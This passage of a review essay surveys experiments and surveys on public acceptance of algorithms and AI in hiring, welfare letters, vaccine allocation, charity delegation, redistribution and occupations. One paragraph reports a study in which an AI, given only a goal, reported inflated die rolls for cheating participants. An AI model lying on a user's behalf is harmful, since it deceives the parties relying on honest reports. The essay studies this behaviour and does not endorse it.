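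Of the minority who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because it would be less biased. One person who preferred the manager complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". A fairer machine would not remove this objection, but the objection is hardly principled, since the person simply hopes for an advantage.

In the second experiment, 369 people considered hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans. Each time, they chose between a biased human and a computer program that ignored characteristics such as gender, age and class. The researchers varied whom the bias helped:

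| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the participant | 63% | 37% |
| Could go either way | 37% | 63% |
| Works against the participant | 19% | 81% |

Most people wanted impartiality when they were at risk but gave it up when it would have left them worse off. The exceptions were the 37% who chose the program even though the human would have favoured them, some of whom may value fair treatment for its own sake.

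The scenario in the third experiment implied prejudice without stating it. The 318 participants imagined being a shop manager applying for a job at a large department store. Half read that people in the industry respected them, and half that people looked down on them. An AI interviewer was chosen by 19% of those who were respected and 41% of those who were looked down on. The researchers summarise their findings as a reversal of preferences once people think about human bias, but preferences reversed only in the second experiment. In the third, most people who had reason to expect prejudice still chose the human. Real applicants rarely know for certain that an admissions officer is biased against them, so the third result is probably closer to everyday life.

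In *Ruled by robots*, a study of income redistribution, worry about human bias did not explain the preference for an algorithm, so impartiality can't be the only reason people prefer a machine.

### Reasons for a refusal

Job applicants can sometimes choose between employers, but people who deal with a public authority usually have no such choice. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions. These concerned an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne who wanted to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her three-year-old, and a business psychology graduate who wanted to take a master's degree in psychology.

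Half of the participants saw letters signed by an official, while the other half saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The human had an average lead of 0.42 points. The published standard errors imply a d of about 0.2 for the refugee and the student and 0.3 for the daycare place, close to the gap for John Smith's three court cases. The lead also depended on the reasons that the letter gave:

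| Decision | Average gap | Gap when the letter gave the specific cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refugee's transfer | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Daycare place | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| University place | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The letters came in five versions. The first gave only the decision. The second added that the office had followed the applicable regulations, which was uninformative but still raised fairness ratings by 0.35 points. The third stated the general criteria and raised ratings by 0.41 points. The last two also explained the individual case. One gave the cause (for example, that the daycare centres the mother had named were full) and raised ratings by 1.02 points. The other explained what would have changed the result (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away) and raised them by 0.93 points.

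Stating the specific cause added about 1.2 points to the automated decision's score and 0.8 to the official's, which cut the official's lead from nearly 0.6 points with no reasons to about 0.2. An automated decision that stated the cause scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision without reasons. Chen and colleagues found that an understandable procedure helped a human judge and an algorithm about equally, so the details of the individual case may explain the machine's larger gain here. If people doubt that a machine examines each case properly, a sentence about their own case is some evidence that it did.

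The gaps don't follow the apparent moral weight of the decisions. Most people would probably see separating a man from his sister as more serious than refusing a child a bilingual daycare place, yet the machine was at a slightly greater disadvantage over daycare. This result doesn't support the weak claim, but it can't refute it either, because the difference is small and Henning and Langenbach didn't measure moral conviction.

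### Winning and losing

Participants in these experiments judged somebody else's letter, whereas Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tried to put people in the applicant's place. They told 929 people in Germany that each would test an AI system together with 40 others. The system would allocate tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants created a username and entered their preferences, while a countdown suggested that other users were joining. Neither the AI nor the other users existed. Each participant got what they wanted in two of the four allocations, chosen at random.

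Getting what they wanted had the strongest effect on whether people found the AI fair, trusted it, accepted its decision and would use it again. The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. A value over 100 counts as extreme evidence, and the values for a favourable outcome were all above 10 to the power of 150. Bayes factors measure how certain an effect is rather than how large it is.

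Esch and colleagues found strong evidence, using Bayes factors, that explaining how the system worked did not affect any of the ratings. Some participants got no explanation, some got a short list of the factors the system considered, and some got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. Henning and Langenbach's results suggest why, since their most effective letters explained the individual result, whereas Esch and colleagues explained only the procedure.

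Participants also rated each task from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely mechanical). On average, all four tasks were borderline, ranging from 44.0 for kindergarten places to 49.7 for garden plots. But individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations between 27 and 29, so some people saw the allocation of garden plots as mostly mechanical and others as mostly human. Those who saw a task as more mechanical rated the AI higher on every measure. Whether a task counts as human or mechanical therefore depends as much on the person judging it as on the task, although a "human" task isn't necessarily a moral one.

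The link between seeing a task as mechanical and accepting the decision was stronger among winners than among losers. The link between seeing a task as mechanical and perceiving the result as fair was stronger among losers.

All the deciders in this experiment were AI systems, so it can't show whether people resent being turned down by a machine more than by an official. In Henning and Langenbach's data, people with children rated the daycare decisions about 0.15 points less fair than people without, probably because they could imagine receiving such a decision. Parents and non-parents did not differ reliably in their ratings of the decisions about the refugee or the student.

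Real allocation is also harsher than the experiment, in which people won half the time. In the town with 20 places, four out of five families do not get one. Approval of the system would probably be lower than the experiment suggests, and so would approval of any official who handed out the same places.

### Lotteries, petitions and professionals

Most experiments compare the machine with a competent human, but public bodies have other ways to share things out, and people may like some of those less than the machine. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how schools should give out scarce tutoring. The study compared a predictive algorithm with four traditional methods: administrative rules, a lottery, petitions from families and the judgement of professionals such as school counsellors.

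Overall, parents considered the algorithm fairer than the alternatives, especially the lottery. A lottery favours nobody, so parents must have wanted more than impartiality. They may have objected that a lottery ignores need, while the algorithm is meant to identify the children who would struggle without help. If so, people who reject maximization when it assigns a value to lives may still want some measure of need when the alternative is chance.

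Parents with lower socioeconomic status and conservative parents preferred the personal knowledge of counsellors and parents, while parents with higher status and liberal parents preferred the impersonal logic of an algorithm. This complicates the finding that people turn to machines when they expect prejudice, since poorer families have more reason to fear that an official will look down on them. One explanation is that they expect the algorithm to disadvantage them too. After parents read about algorithmic bias, those it would directly harm opposed the algorithm most strongly.

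*Automatically disadvantaged?*, from the Max Planck Society, similarly reports that many British participants in a study of plans to use AI for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, would prefer human case workers even if the AI were just as fast and accurate. This looks more like a principled objection than the parents' views do, but a case worker may also have discretion, which speed and accuracy don't capture.

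Participants may also misunderstand the alternative. The American kidney waiting list is a matching process that weighs medical, ethical and logistical factors, as the research institute Data & Society points out. More than 100,000 people are waiting, and an algorithm coordinates about 15,000 transplants a year. Many people instead picture a queue in which the person who has waited longest comes first, so they may not realize that preferring the waiting list to an algorithm means choosing between two algorithms.

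### Vaccines and organs

If moral weight drives the aversion, the aversion should be strongest when the scarce good can save a life. Lünich and Kieslich's experiment used one such good, the COVID-19 vaccine. Between 26 March and 12 April 2021, before vaccination opened to the general public in Germany, they showed 1,602 Germans a plan for allocating the vaccine. The plan came from either the country's standing commission on vaccination or an algorithm, and it put either teachers or prisoners first.

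Participants had already rated how they would feel about early vaccination for various groups, on a scale from 1 to 5. Teachers scored 4.31 and prisoners 2.09, although both groups were at high risk of infection. Participants then rated the plan's legitimacy, meaning whether they accepted it, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it as valid. The average was 3.34 when teachers came first and 2.68 when prisoners did, an effect size (d) of nearly 0.6.

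Whether a commission or an algorithm had made the plan hardly affected how legitimate it seemed. In a model that controls for trust in the decider, the baseline score was 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the algorithm. With about 800 people per decider, a true gap of up to roughly 0.15 points would also fit the data, but that is small compared with the effect of which group came first. Participants trusted the commission slightly more (2.93 against 2.77), but trust in the decider had no reliable effect on the plan's perceived legitimacy.

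The study asked participants about the plan, not about who should draw it up. Ratings of whether it was permissible for an algorithm or a commission to do so might have shown a larger gap. The published model also assumes the same penalty for putting prisoners first, whether an algorithm or a commission decides, so it can't show whether an unpopular choice damages an algorithm more. Participants were undecided about the general idea. Their average rating of algorithms as a workable way to distribute the vaccine was 2.88, just below the middle of the scale.

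Other research on life-saving goods also finds some openness to machines. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, survey participants appeared to support using AI to allocate donor livers. The researchers note that this support matters because people who distrust the system might stop donating. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, call autonomous technology "a compelling alternative to humans" for this task. These results can be consistent with the more cautious views in the kidney interviews, since a person may support AI in the process and still want a doctor to sign off.

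There is also a practical reason for caution about letting today's chatbots make such choices. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study led by Penn State University that asked leading language models which of several patients should get the only available kidney, then compared their answers with people's answers in earlier studies. The models gave priority to very different characteristics than people did, and showed little of the indecision that people express when there is no clear right answer. People who suspect that a machine would choose by a standard they do not share are therefore sometimes right. A transplant formula whose weights a committee has debated in public is a different kind of machine, but surveys that ask only about "AI" don't tell participants which kind they are judging.

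### Which goods, which alternative and who loses

The kind of good being allocated seems to affect acceptance of machines less than the boundary between moral and technical decisions would predict. Aversion was clearest in hiring, where about three quarters of people chose the human. The gap in fairness was larger for daycare than for refugees, and there was almost none for vaccines. But the human alternatives also differed, from an HR manager who might respond to charm to a national commission of experts whose job is to apply criteria. None of the experiments compared life-saving goods with ordinary ones while keeping the human alternative the same, so they can't establish that people mind machines less when lives are at stake.

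Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation is an adequate account. He mentions distrust of institutions as one reason people may reject a useful system. Such distrust fits the divide among American parents better than any ranking of tasks by moral weight does.

The effect of losing out is better established than the effect of which good is being shared out, because the evidence comes from both imagined applications and a simulated allocation. Losing lowers people's opinion of any decider, so a fair comparison sets how losers feel about the machine against how they would have felt about its predecessor. A school that replaces a lottery for tutoring with an algorithm may well gain support even among some families who miss out. The same algorithm would probably meet more resistance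 if it replaced a counsellor who knew the children and if it gave no reasons for its refusals.

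## Experiments that record behaviour

Most participants in the experiments so far judged a machine in a story. Nobody who rated HealthComp had to decide about Jason's operation, so objecting to the computer had no consequences for them. Economists have run a smaller number of experiments in which people face a real decision that affects somebody else and can let a machine make it. In several of these, participants accepted the machine more readily than the ratings would suggest.

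### Passing on a task that affects somebody else

In the first of these experiments, Gogoll and Uhl (2018, *Rage against the machine*) let participants delegate a mathematical task to a machine or to another person. Mistakes cost a third person money, so the choice was moral in the minimal sense economists use, that it affected someone else. Consistent with the ratings, participants were reluctant to use the machine, and impartial observers rewarded them less for choosing it than for choosing a person.

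Gogoll and Uhl also measured how useful people expected the machine to be and how much they trusted it. Neither factor explained the reluctance, so they concluded that people are averse to machines in the moral domain as such. The task supports this conclusion, because few people doubt that a machine can do sums. But they ruled out only two alternatives, and some participants may have felt that they owed the third person some effort of their own.

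The same two researchers and Till Feier got a different result in a later experiment, described in *Hiding Behind Machines*. In 2019, they gave 149 participants at a German university five minutes each to solve ten visual puzzles. The participants then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, and showed everyone a chart of the delegate's errors. A computer then picked one puzzle at random, and a third person received a bonus if the answer that counted was right.

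That third person could add up to €4 to the decider's pay or take up to €4 away. They set an amount for each possible case before learning which one had occurred:

| Delegate on offer and result | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, right answer | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Person, wrong answer | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Machine, right answer | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Machine, wrong answer | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

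After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the machine got 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). People who had delegated to a person got only 10 cents more, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that machines can help people evade punishment, although the average punishment here was a smaller tip. The difference between the two gaps, about 35 cents, could also be chance. The published p-values imply that it has a standard error of about 27 cents, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

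The participants do not seem to have sought this protection. Of the 73 people who could delegate the task to a machine, 41 (56%) did so, compared with 35 of the 76 (46%) who could delegate it to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of mistakes people thought they had made themselves did predict delegation. The reluctance that Gogoll and Uhl had found did not reappear once participants could see that the machine was as good as a person.

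The two experiments also used different judges. Impartial observers assessed the delegation in the first. In the second, the judges were the people whose bonus was at stake, and they were no harsher on someone who had used a machine.

### Choosing between two donations

A puzzle with a right answer is a poor substitute for a moral dilemma. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments, with 5,639 participants in total, that used a decision with no right answer.

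Participants read about two charities that the charity evaluator GiveWell rates among the best. A $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation to Helen Keller International would buy vitamin A for seven children. Both malaria and vitamin A deficiency kill young children. The malaria donation would go ahead unless the participant switched to the other one within 20 seconds. This design imitates the trolley problem, in which a bystander can let a runaway tram kill several people or divert it so that it kills one. The researchers paid out the chosen donation for one participant in ten, and the choice had no effect on the participant's own pay.

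Before choosing, half the participants could press a button to delegate to an AI, and the other half could delegate to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Anyone who delegated would skip the decision and never learn which charity got the money. The instructions did not explain how the AI worked.

The first study had 800 participants, most of them students in Karlsruhe. When the delegate was an AI, 17% delegated the decision, compared with 6.75% when it was a person. Half of the participants had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy. Hüholt and Szech had expected this harsher version to increase delegation, especially to the AI, but it had no reliable effect. Most participants (68%) rated the situation as morally significant or very significant.

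The second study used larger samples that matched the German population by age and gender and the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. Delegation was more common, at 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for the person. The gap did not differ reliably between the two countries or by age, gender or ethnicity.

This study also tested whether people act as they answer. Half of the participants faced the real decision, and the other half only said what they would do:

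| Delegate on offer | Hypothetical decision | Real decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Real consequences made the AI more attractive and the person less so, which widened the gap between them from about 5 percentage points to nearly 14. The hypothetical answers correctly showed a preference for the AI but greatly understated it. More than half of the widening came from people who no longer wanted to leave a real decision to a stranger.

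The paper misleadingly describes delegation to the AI as 40% less likely in hypothetical decisions than in real ones. The odds of delegating (the share who delegated divided by the share who did not) were 2.23 times as high for the AI as for the person in real decisions, and 1.34 times as high in hypothetical ones. The second ratio is 40% lower than the first, but the share of people who chose the AI fell by only 3.8 percentage points.

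The two versions also differed on screen. In the real one, people pressed a button to delegate or clicked "Next" to carry on, while in the hypothetical one they ticked one of two answers. That could have changed how often people delegated, but it is hard to see why it would raise the rate for one delegate and lower it for the other. A further check with 592 Americans ruled out another explanation, that people did not want to burden a stranger. With the original wording, 11% delegated to a person, compared with 11.6% when the text stressed that the other person had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. The rate for the AI was 18.6%.

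### Responsibility and convenient beliefs

Earlier experiments with human delegates had shown that when someone delegates a decision, both they and other people see some of the responsibility for it as passing to the delegate. Economists call this responsibility shifting. In the classic cases, the delegator also makes money from a selfish choice. Nobody gained money in the donation experiments, so the benefit of delegating would have been relief from an unpleasant choice.

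In the second study, 16.8% of the people who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41.0% of those who found it very difficult. People who delegated rated their own responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a 5-point scale, and a further 0.24 points lower if the delegate was an AI. However, people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

A human delegate would have spared people the decision just as well, so relief alone cannot explain why they preferred the AI. Hüholt and Szech suggest that the AI also gives people an excuse. Leaving a moral choice to a random stranger looks like dodging it, whereas leaving it to an AI can look sensible if the AI might decide better. Since nobody knows how good an AI is at such choices, people can believe it would decide better when that suits them.

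To test this, the researchers asked all participants how well an AI can make such decisions. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate to a person, AI's average rating was 2.47 in both cases. On the measures of mind perception, participants also rated AI as slightly more able to feel when they had a real decision to delegate to it (1.83 against 1.70), but no more able to think.

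Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the real decision must have caused the higher ratings, though not necessarily through self-deception. People who read that an AI would direct actual donations may have inferred that the researchers had a good one. But in that case their opinion of the AI in this particular situation should have risen most. The largest rise was instead for the broadest statement, that AI can make good moral decisions, which fits the self-serving explanation better. The effect is small (d = 0.17), and even the people with the strongest motive to think well of the AI leaned slightly towards doubting it, with an average rating of 2.81, below the middle of the scale.

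In the first study, 12 of the 27 people who delegated to a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility, and one expected a better decision. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 13 mentioned responsibility and 30 expected a better decision. So about the same number in each group admitted to shedding responsibility, and most of the AI's additional support came from people who expected it to decide better. Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is often an excuse, but acknowledge that people who use chatbots may sincerely trust an AI more than they trust the average stranger.

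Other experiments have had mixed results on whether machines relieve people of responsibility. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people divide money jointly with either another person or a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. Unlike the people who delegated the donation, these participants still had a say in the decision.

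Research on cheating more strongly supports the idea that people use vagueness as an excuse. In one task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), participants earned one cent for each point on a die roll and could let an AI report the result for them. According to *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the cheating rate was about 25% when people had to give the AI explicit rules and over 85% when they only had to give it a goal, which spared them from writing down the lie. This compares two ways of instructing a machine, so it cannot show whether people cheat more through a machine than through a human assistant.

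People may also avoid learning why a machine decided as it did. Hüholt (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*) ran two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, that showed people an AI's decision in either a trolley-type dilemma or a matched neutral situation and offered them an explanation. Most people wanted the explanation. But the moral dilemma made people more anxious and more intent on defending their existing views, and those with that intent were less likely to read the explanation, especially if the AI had disagreed with them. This matters for any system in which a human has to check the machine's moral decisions.

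### How far the donation result reaches

The donation experiments refute the idea that people always prefer a human to a machine for moral decisions, but they don't refute the earlier findings on permissibility.

Even when the decision was real and an AI was available, 70% of participants used neither delegate and decided for themselves. Bigman and Gray's participants could not do this because they had to choose between a doctor and a computer.

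The human delegate was also a random participant who knew no more about malaria than anyone else. Hüholt and Szech argue that expertise matters less in a dilemma with no right answer. People may disagree, since they give doctors and judges authority over questions that medicine and law alone cannot settle. A version with an experienced aid worker as the human delegate would show how much of the AI's lead depends on the human's lack of expertise.

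The researchers regard their gap as a lower bound, because a description of how the AI works could have reassured people. But an accurate description might have had the opposite effect. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the same group that the human delegate came from. People who chose the AI in the hope of a better decision would have had little reason to choose it after reading that.

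The choice also affected children who had no say in it. Handing a decision to an AI to avoid making it oneself is different from accepting an AI's decision about one's own child. Both donations were good, so nobody would have accused the AI of causing a death, whichever charity it picked.

Neither study included a decision without moral content. People might prefer an AI to a stranger by the same margin when choosing a film, in which case the preference would have nothing to do with morality.

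### Letting an algorithm divide the money

In *Ruled by robots*, an experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, participants in Hamburg, nearly all of them students, chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. They first earned tokens in three tasks that represented different sources of income: a coin toss for luck, counting zeros against the clock for effort, and an intelligence test question for talent. The researchers then put them into pairs and showed both partners what each had earned. Each partner then made the choice, and if they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

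The human decision-maker was an uninvolved participant who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". Participants read that the algorithm would apply the patterns in a survey of several hundred people who had said what they considered fair. When one partner had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of the 506 people surveyed had left the tokens where they were and 22% had split them equally, so the algorithm made these choices with probabilities of 76% and 22%.

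In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, people chose the algorithm over the human about 64% of the time, whether or not a human could have favoured one partner. The researchers had expected people to prefer the human when there was no risk of bias. The 1,152 choices came from only 192 people, who chose six times each. But even if everyone had given the same answer all six times, the margin of error would run from about 57% to 70%, still above an even split.

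People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent, but not those who were ahead because of the coin toss, were more likely than others to choose the human. They may have hoped that a person would respect what they had earned, although the researchers found little sign that participants worked out which idea of fairness would suit them best.

After seeing the results, participants rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point higher on 7-point scales for fairness and satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for what each person had gained or lost. But when the researchers added sessions in which participants could not choose the decider, the fairness gap fell to 0.12 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

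The content of the decision mattered far more. Losing tokens lowered the fairness rating by about 0.9 points, and a division that followed no consistent principle lowered it by about 1.4. A decider was inconsistent if, for example, they equalised what people had earned through effort but let the winner of the coin toss keep everything. The algorithm produced such divisions 13% of the time and the humans 3%, because the algorithm drew separately for luck, effort and talent. Inconsistent decisions annoyed participants equally whether a human or the algorithm made them, and participants tolerated principles that differed from their own.

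These results appear to be the opposite of those from the experiment in which most workers chose a human with discretion over a computer. But that computer applied a rule picked by lottery, whereas the Hamburg algorithm represented the views of several hundred people and the alternative was one stranger. Some participants may have seen the algorithm as an opinion poll. Chugunova and Luhan point out that people who dislike risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which counts against the idea that participants were avoiding one person's whims. They suggest that it may have appealed because it treats all cases alike, but call this speculation.

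Participants earned less than €9 on average, so the experiment can only show that people let an algorithm divide small sums. But redistribution is more like tax policy than forecasting is, because it has no objectively correct answer and directly affects who gets what.

### Advice that comes with reasons

A machine can also influence a moral decision without making it. Myers and Everett found that people trust an AI's moral advice less than a human's. The advice may still affect what people decide.

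Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas like the trolley problem. One group answered alone, and another answered in a video call with six people who were secretly following a script. Two more groups heard a synthetic voice that they took for an AI, although a member of the team was playing recordings. The voice gave one of these groups only its answer, and gave the other a sentence or two of justification as well, such as an appeal to minimising harm. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the usual moral view.

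The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from a reference answer, so a lower number means more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that did, and 1.12 with the human majority. The last two averages did not differ significantly, and both were lower than the first, with an effect size (d) of about 0.8.

People also conformed differently to a group on a video call than to an AI that gave reasons. They answered aloud and then in writing, and the two answers differed 56% of the time with the group but only 2.6% of the time with the AI. Many people seem to have agreed with the group to avoid embarrassment, then written down what they really thought, and to have had less need to pretend with a machine. One participant said, "A crowd might judge me," and asked what an AI could do to them.

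Venerina and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, possibly for longer than a group would. They measured nothing after the session, so the claim about duration is a guess. They also had no condition in which humans gave reasons, and a good argument may persuade people whoever makes it. The paper doesn't clearly explain how the researchers derived the reference answers from the group that had answered alone. The interviews do support their interpretation, since participants tended to dismiss the AI that gave no reasons as a "soulless machine" or as badly trained.

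The experiment had about 40 people in each group, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, people who would never let an AI make a moral decision may still make the decision an AI recommends and think of it as their own.

### Observer, delegator and person affected

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from participants' different roles. Observers judge whether a machine should have authority, delegators can use the machine to avoid making a hard choice themselves, and people affected by the decision have to live with the result.

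Bigman and Gray's participants were observers with no decision to escape from and no money at stake, so they had nothing to weigh against their objections. The donors in Hüholt and Szech's experiments were delegators, and delegating to the machine gave them relief and perhaps an excuse. The decision affected the Hamburg students because it redistributed their own earnings. Their choice of decider did not measurably depend on whether a human might favour or disadvantage them.

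Hüholt and Szech describe research that compares these positions more directly. In a study of a fictional layoff by Freisinger and Schneider, people who would have to decide on their own behalf were more willing to leave the decision to an AI than people deciding for others. The people affected preferred a human, at least when nobody was deciding on another person's behalf. In interviews, the main reason for delegating was to lighten their responsibility. Similarly, people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but would rather not ride in one. Dong and Bocian found that people hold an AI more responsible for a wrong they committed with it than for one somebody else committed with it.

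The distinction between delegators and people affected by a decision doesn't explain all the results. Gogoll and Uhl's participants were delegators too, but they avoided the machine, possibly because doing sums isn't a burden people want to hand over. Among people affected by a decision, most of the imaginary job applicants chose the HR manager, while most of the Hamburg students chose the algorithm. This may be partly because the human alternative was an experienced manager for the applicants and an unknown participant for the students.

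Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed over 110 experiments on how people deal with machines and concluded that acceptance depends on the task, how well people expect the machine to perform, and how much authority it has. Acceptance also depends on the position of the person answering.

In a public office, the caseworker who faces painful decisions is the delegator, the applicant is the person affected, and the voter who reads about the decisions in the newspaper is an observer. An office could therefore begin to rely on a machine for its hardest cases because its staff find it a relief, while most voters would still say that a person should decide.

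## Surveys across many uses and occupations

Most of the experiments so far compared fewer than ten tasks, which the researchers had picked. Comparing a parole hearing with an advertising flyer will probably show a gap in acceptance of machines, but not whether the tasks in between would fill it. A survey covering hundreds of tasks can show that, but its respondents usually judge only the machine, not a person doing the same job.

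### 940 occupations, rated twice

In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a set of seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), each participant read the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly assigned occupations. For each one, they said whether AI with its current capabilities should help workers with the core tasks, and whether it should take those tasks over. They then answered again, imagining an AI that does the job better than people and at a much lower cost.

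A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations with current AI and in 58% with better and cheaper AI. Support for AI as an assistant is far higher, at 94 to 96% according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business.

Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations depends on how well AI performs and fades as it improves, but their figures support a narrower claim. At first, about 658 of the 940 occupations had no majority for automation. With the better AI, a majority supported automating about 266 of these, or two in five. The other 392 still had no majority, although support may have risen there too.

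The rise from 30% to 58% may also be somewhat inflated, because everyone answered the two questions in the same order and could see what had changed between them. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, a machine's better success rate persuaded people only when they could compare it directly with the doctor's, and Friis and Riley's participants made a similar comparison. The scenario also improved both quality and price, so the answers can't show which one persuaded people.

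### The repugnance scale

Economists and sociologists use moral repugnance to explain why many societies forbid some trades, such as organ sales, that buyers and sellers would both agree to. Friis and Riley apply the concept to AI, defining it as the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well the AI performs. Participants rated seven statements per occupation, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The average rating, from 1 to 7, is the occupation's repugnance score.

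| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

An occupation counts as repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval of its score lies above 4, the neutral midpoint. It counts as permissible if the whole interval lies below 4, and as ambivalent otherwise. By this rule, 12% of occupations, or about 113, are repugnant to automate.

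The 12% figure depends on the size of the survey. The 23,570 ratings average about 25 people per occupation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is a guess, the confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the mean, and an occupation needs a mean score of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. With 100 people per occupation, 4.35 would be enough. A larger survey would therefore probably classify more occupations as closed and more as open.

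Repugnance toward 12% of occupations also doesn't explain why so many others lacked majority support. If all the repugnant occupations are among the 392 that never reached a majority, about 280 remain where most people didn't support a better and cheaper machine but didn't clearly find it repugnant either. The public would automate about the same number today. Some people may have been thinking of the workers who would lose their jobs, and others may not have believed in the imaginary AI.

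### Care, and one kind of judge

Most of the closed occupations have little to do with moral trade-offs. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* says that what they share is caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership, and the Poznań summary adds artists and funeral directors. A childcare worker comforting a crying toddler isn't weighing one person's interests against another's, and people seem to see the job as moral because it involves care. Athletes don't fit that description, but spectators care that a person is running the race. In nearly all of these jobs, who does the work is part of what people value.

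Administrative law judges are the exception, and they matter most for government. They hear disputes between citizens and public agencies, such as appeals against the refusal of a disability benefit. Their score is almost the same as family therapists'. This is the survey's strongest result for the view that people reserve moral decisions for humans, and it concerns ordinary administrative work.

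Transportation planners, at 2.38, are near the other end. Yet a planner who chooses the route of a bypass also chooses which homes it passes. People apparently rate an occupation by what its title brings to mind, and give little weight to the moral trade-offs within technical work.

Ratings of whole occupations can miss the distinctions people make between tasks within a job. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would give to generative AI. One lecturer would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, which "wouldn't be my contribution". The Harvard institute puts the occupation of fraud examiner in what Friis and Riley call a moral friction zone, where AI is capable but people reject it. But in another survey, Americans rated the task of detecting fraud in financial transactions among the most acceptable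 uses of AI on the list.

### One hundred uses of AI

That other survey is reported in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). Its 589 participants (587 in one place in the paper) matched the American population by sex, age and political affiliation. The survey covered 80 uses of AI and 20 ways of treating it, such as thanking or insulting it. Each participant saw 12 of these 100 items at random, ticked which of five descriptions applied to each, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, so about 70 people rated each item. The ratings of driverless cars, grading and hiring quoted earlier come from the same data.

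| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Ticked "risky" | Ticked "unnatural" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launching conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 64% |
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% |
| First police interrogation of suspects | 2.46 | 77% | 52% |
| Drafting new political policies | 2.62 | 69% | 44% |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 20% |
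| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 25% |
| One's own medical treatment | 3.73 | 77% | 26% |
| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 38% |
| Predicting and preventing crime | 4.00 | 63% | 38% |
| Salary payments | 4.22 | 50% | 26% |
| Personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 7% |
| Detecting fraud | 5.60 | 33% | 17% |
| Staff schedules | 5.70 | 13% | 15% |

The order broadly fits the weak claim. Work that judges, soldiers, police officers and legislators do now ranks at the bottom, and the first five rows of the table are all among the 20 least acceptable of the 80 uses. Staff scheduling is the third most acceptable.

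When the 80 uses are ranked by average score, the widest gap between neighbours is 0.41 points, and it separates the two items about launching weapons from the rest. Among the rest, no gap is wider than 0.30. There is no shared point at which the public starts to refuse, though averages can hide boundaries that individuals draw in different places.

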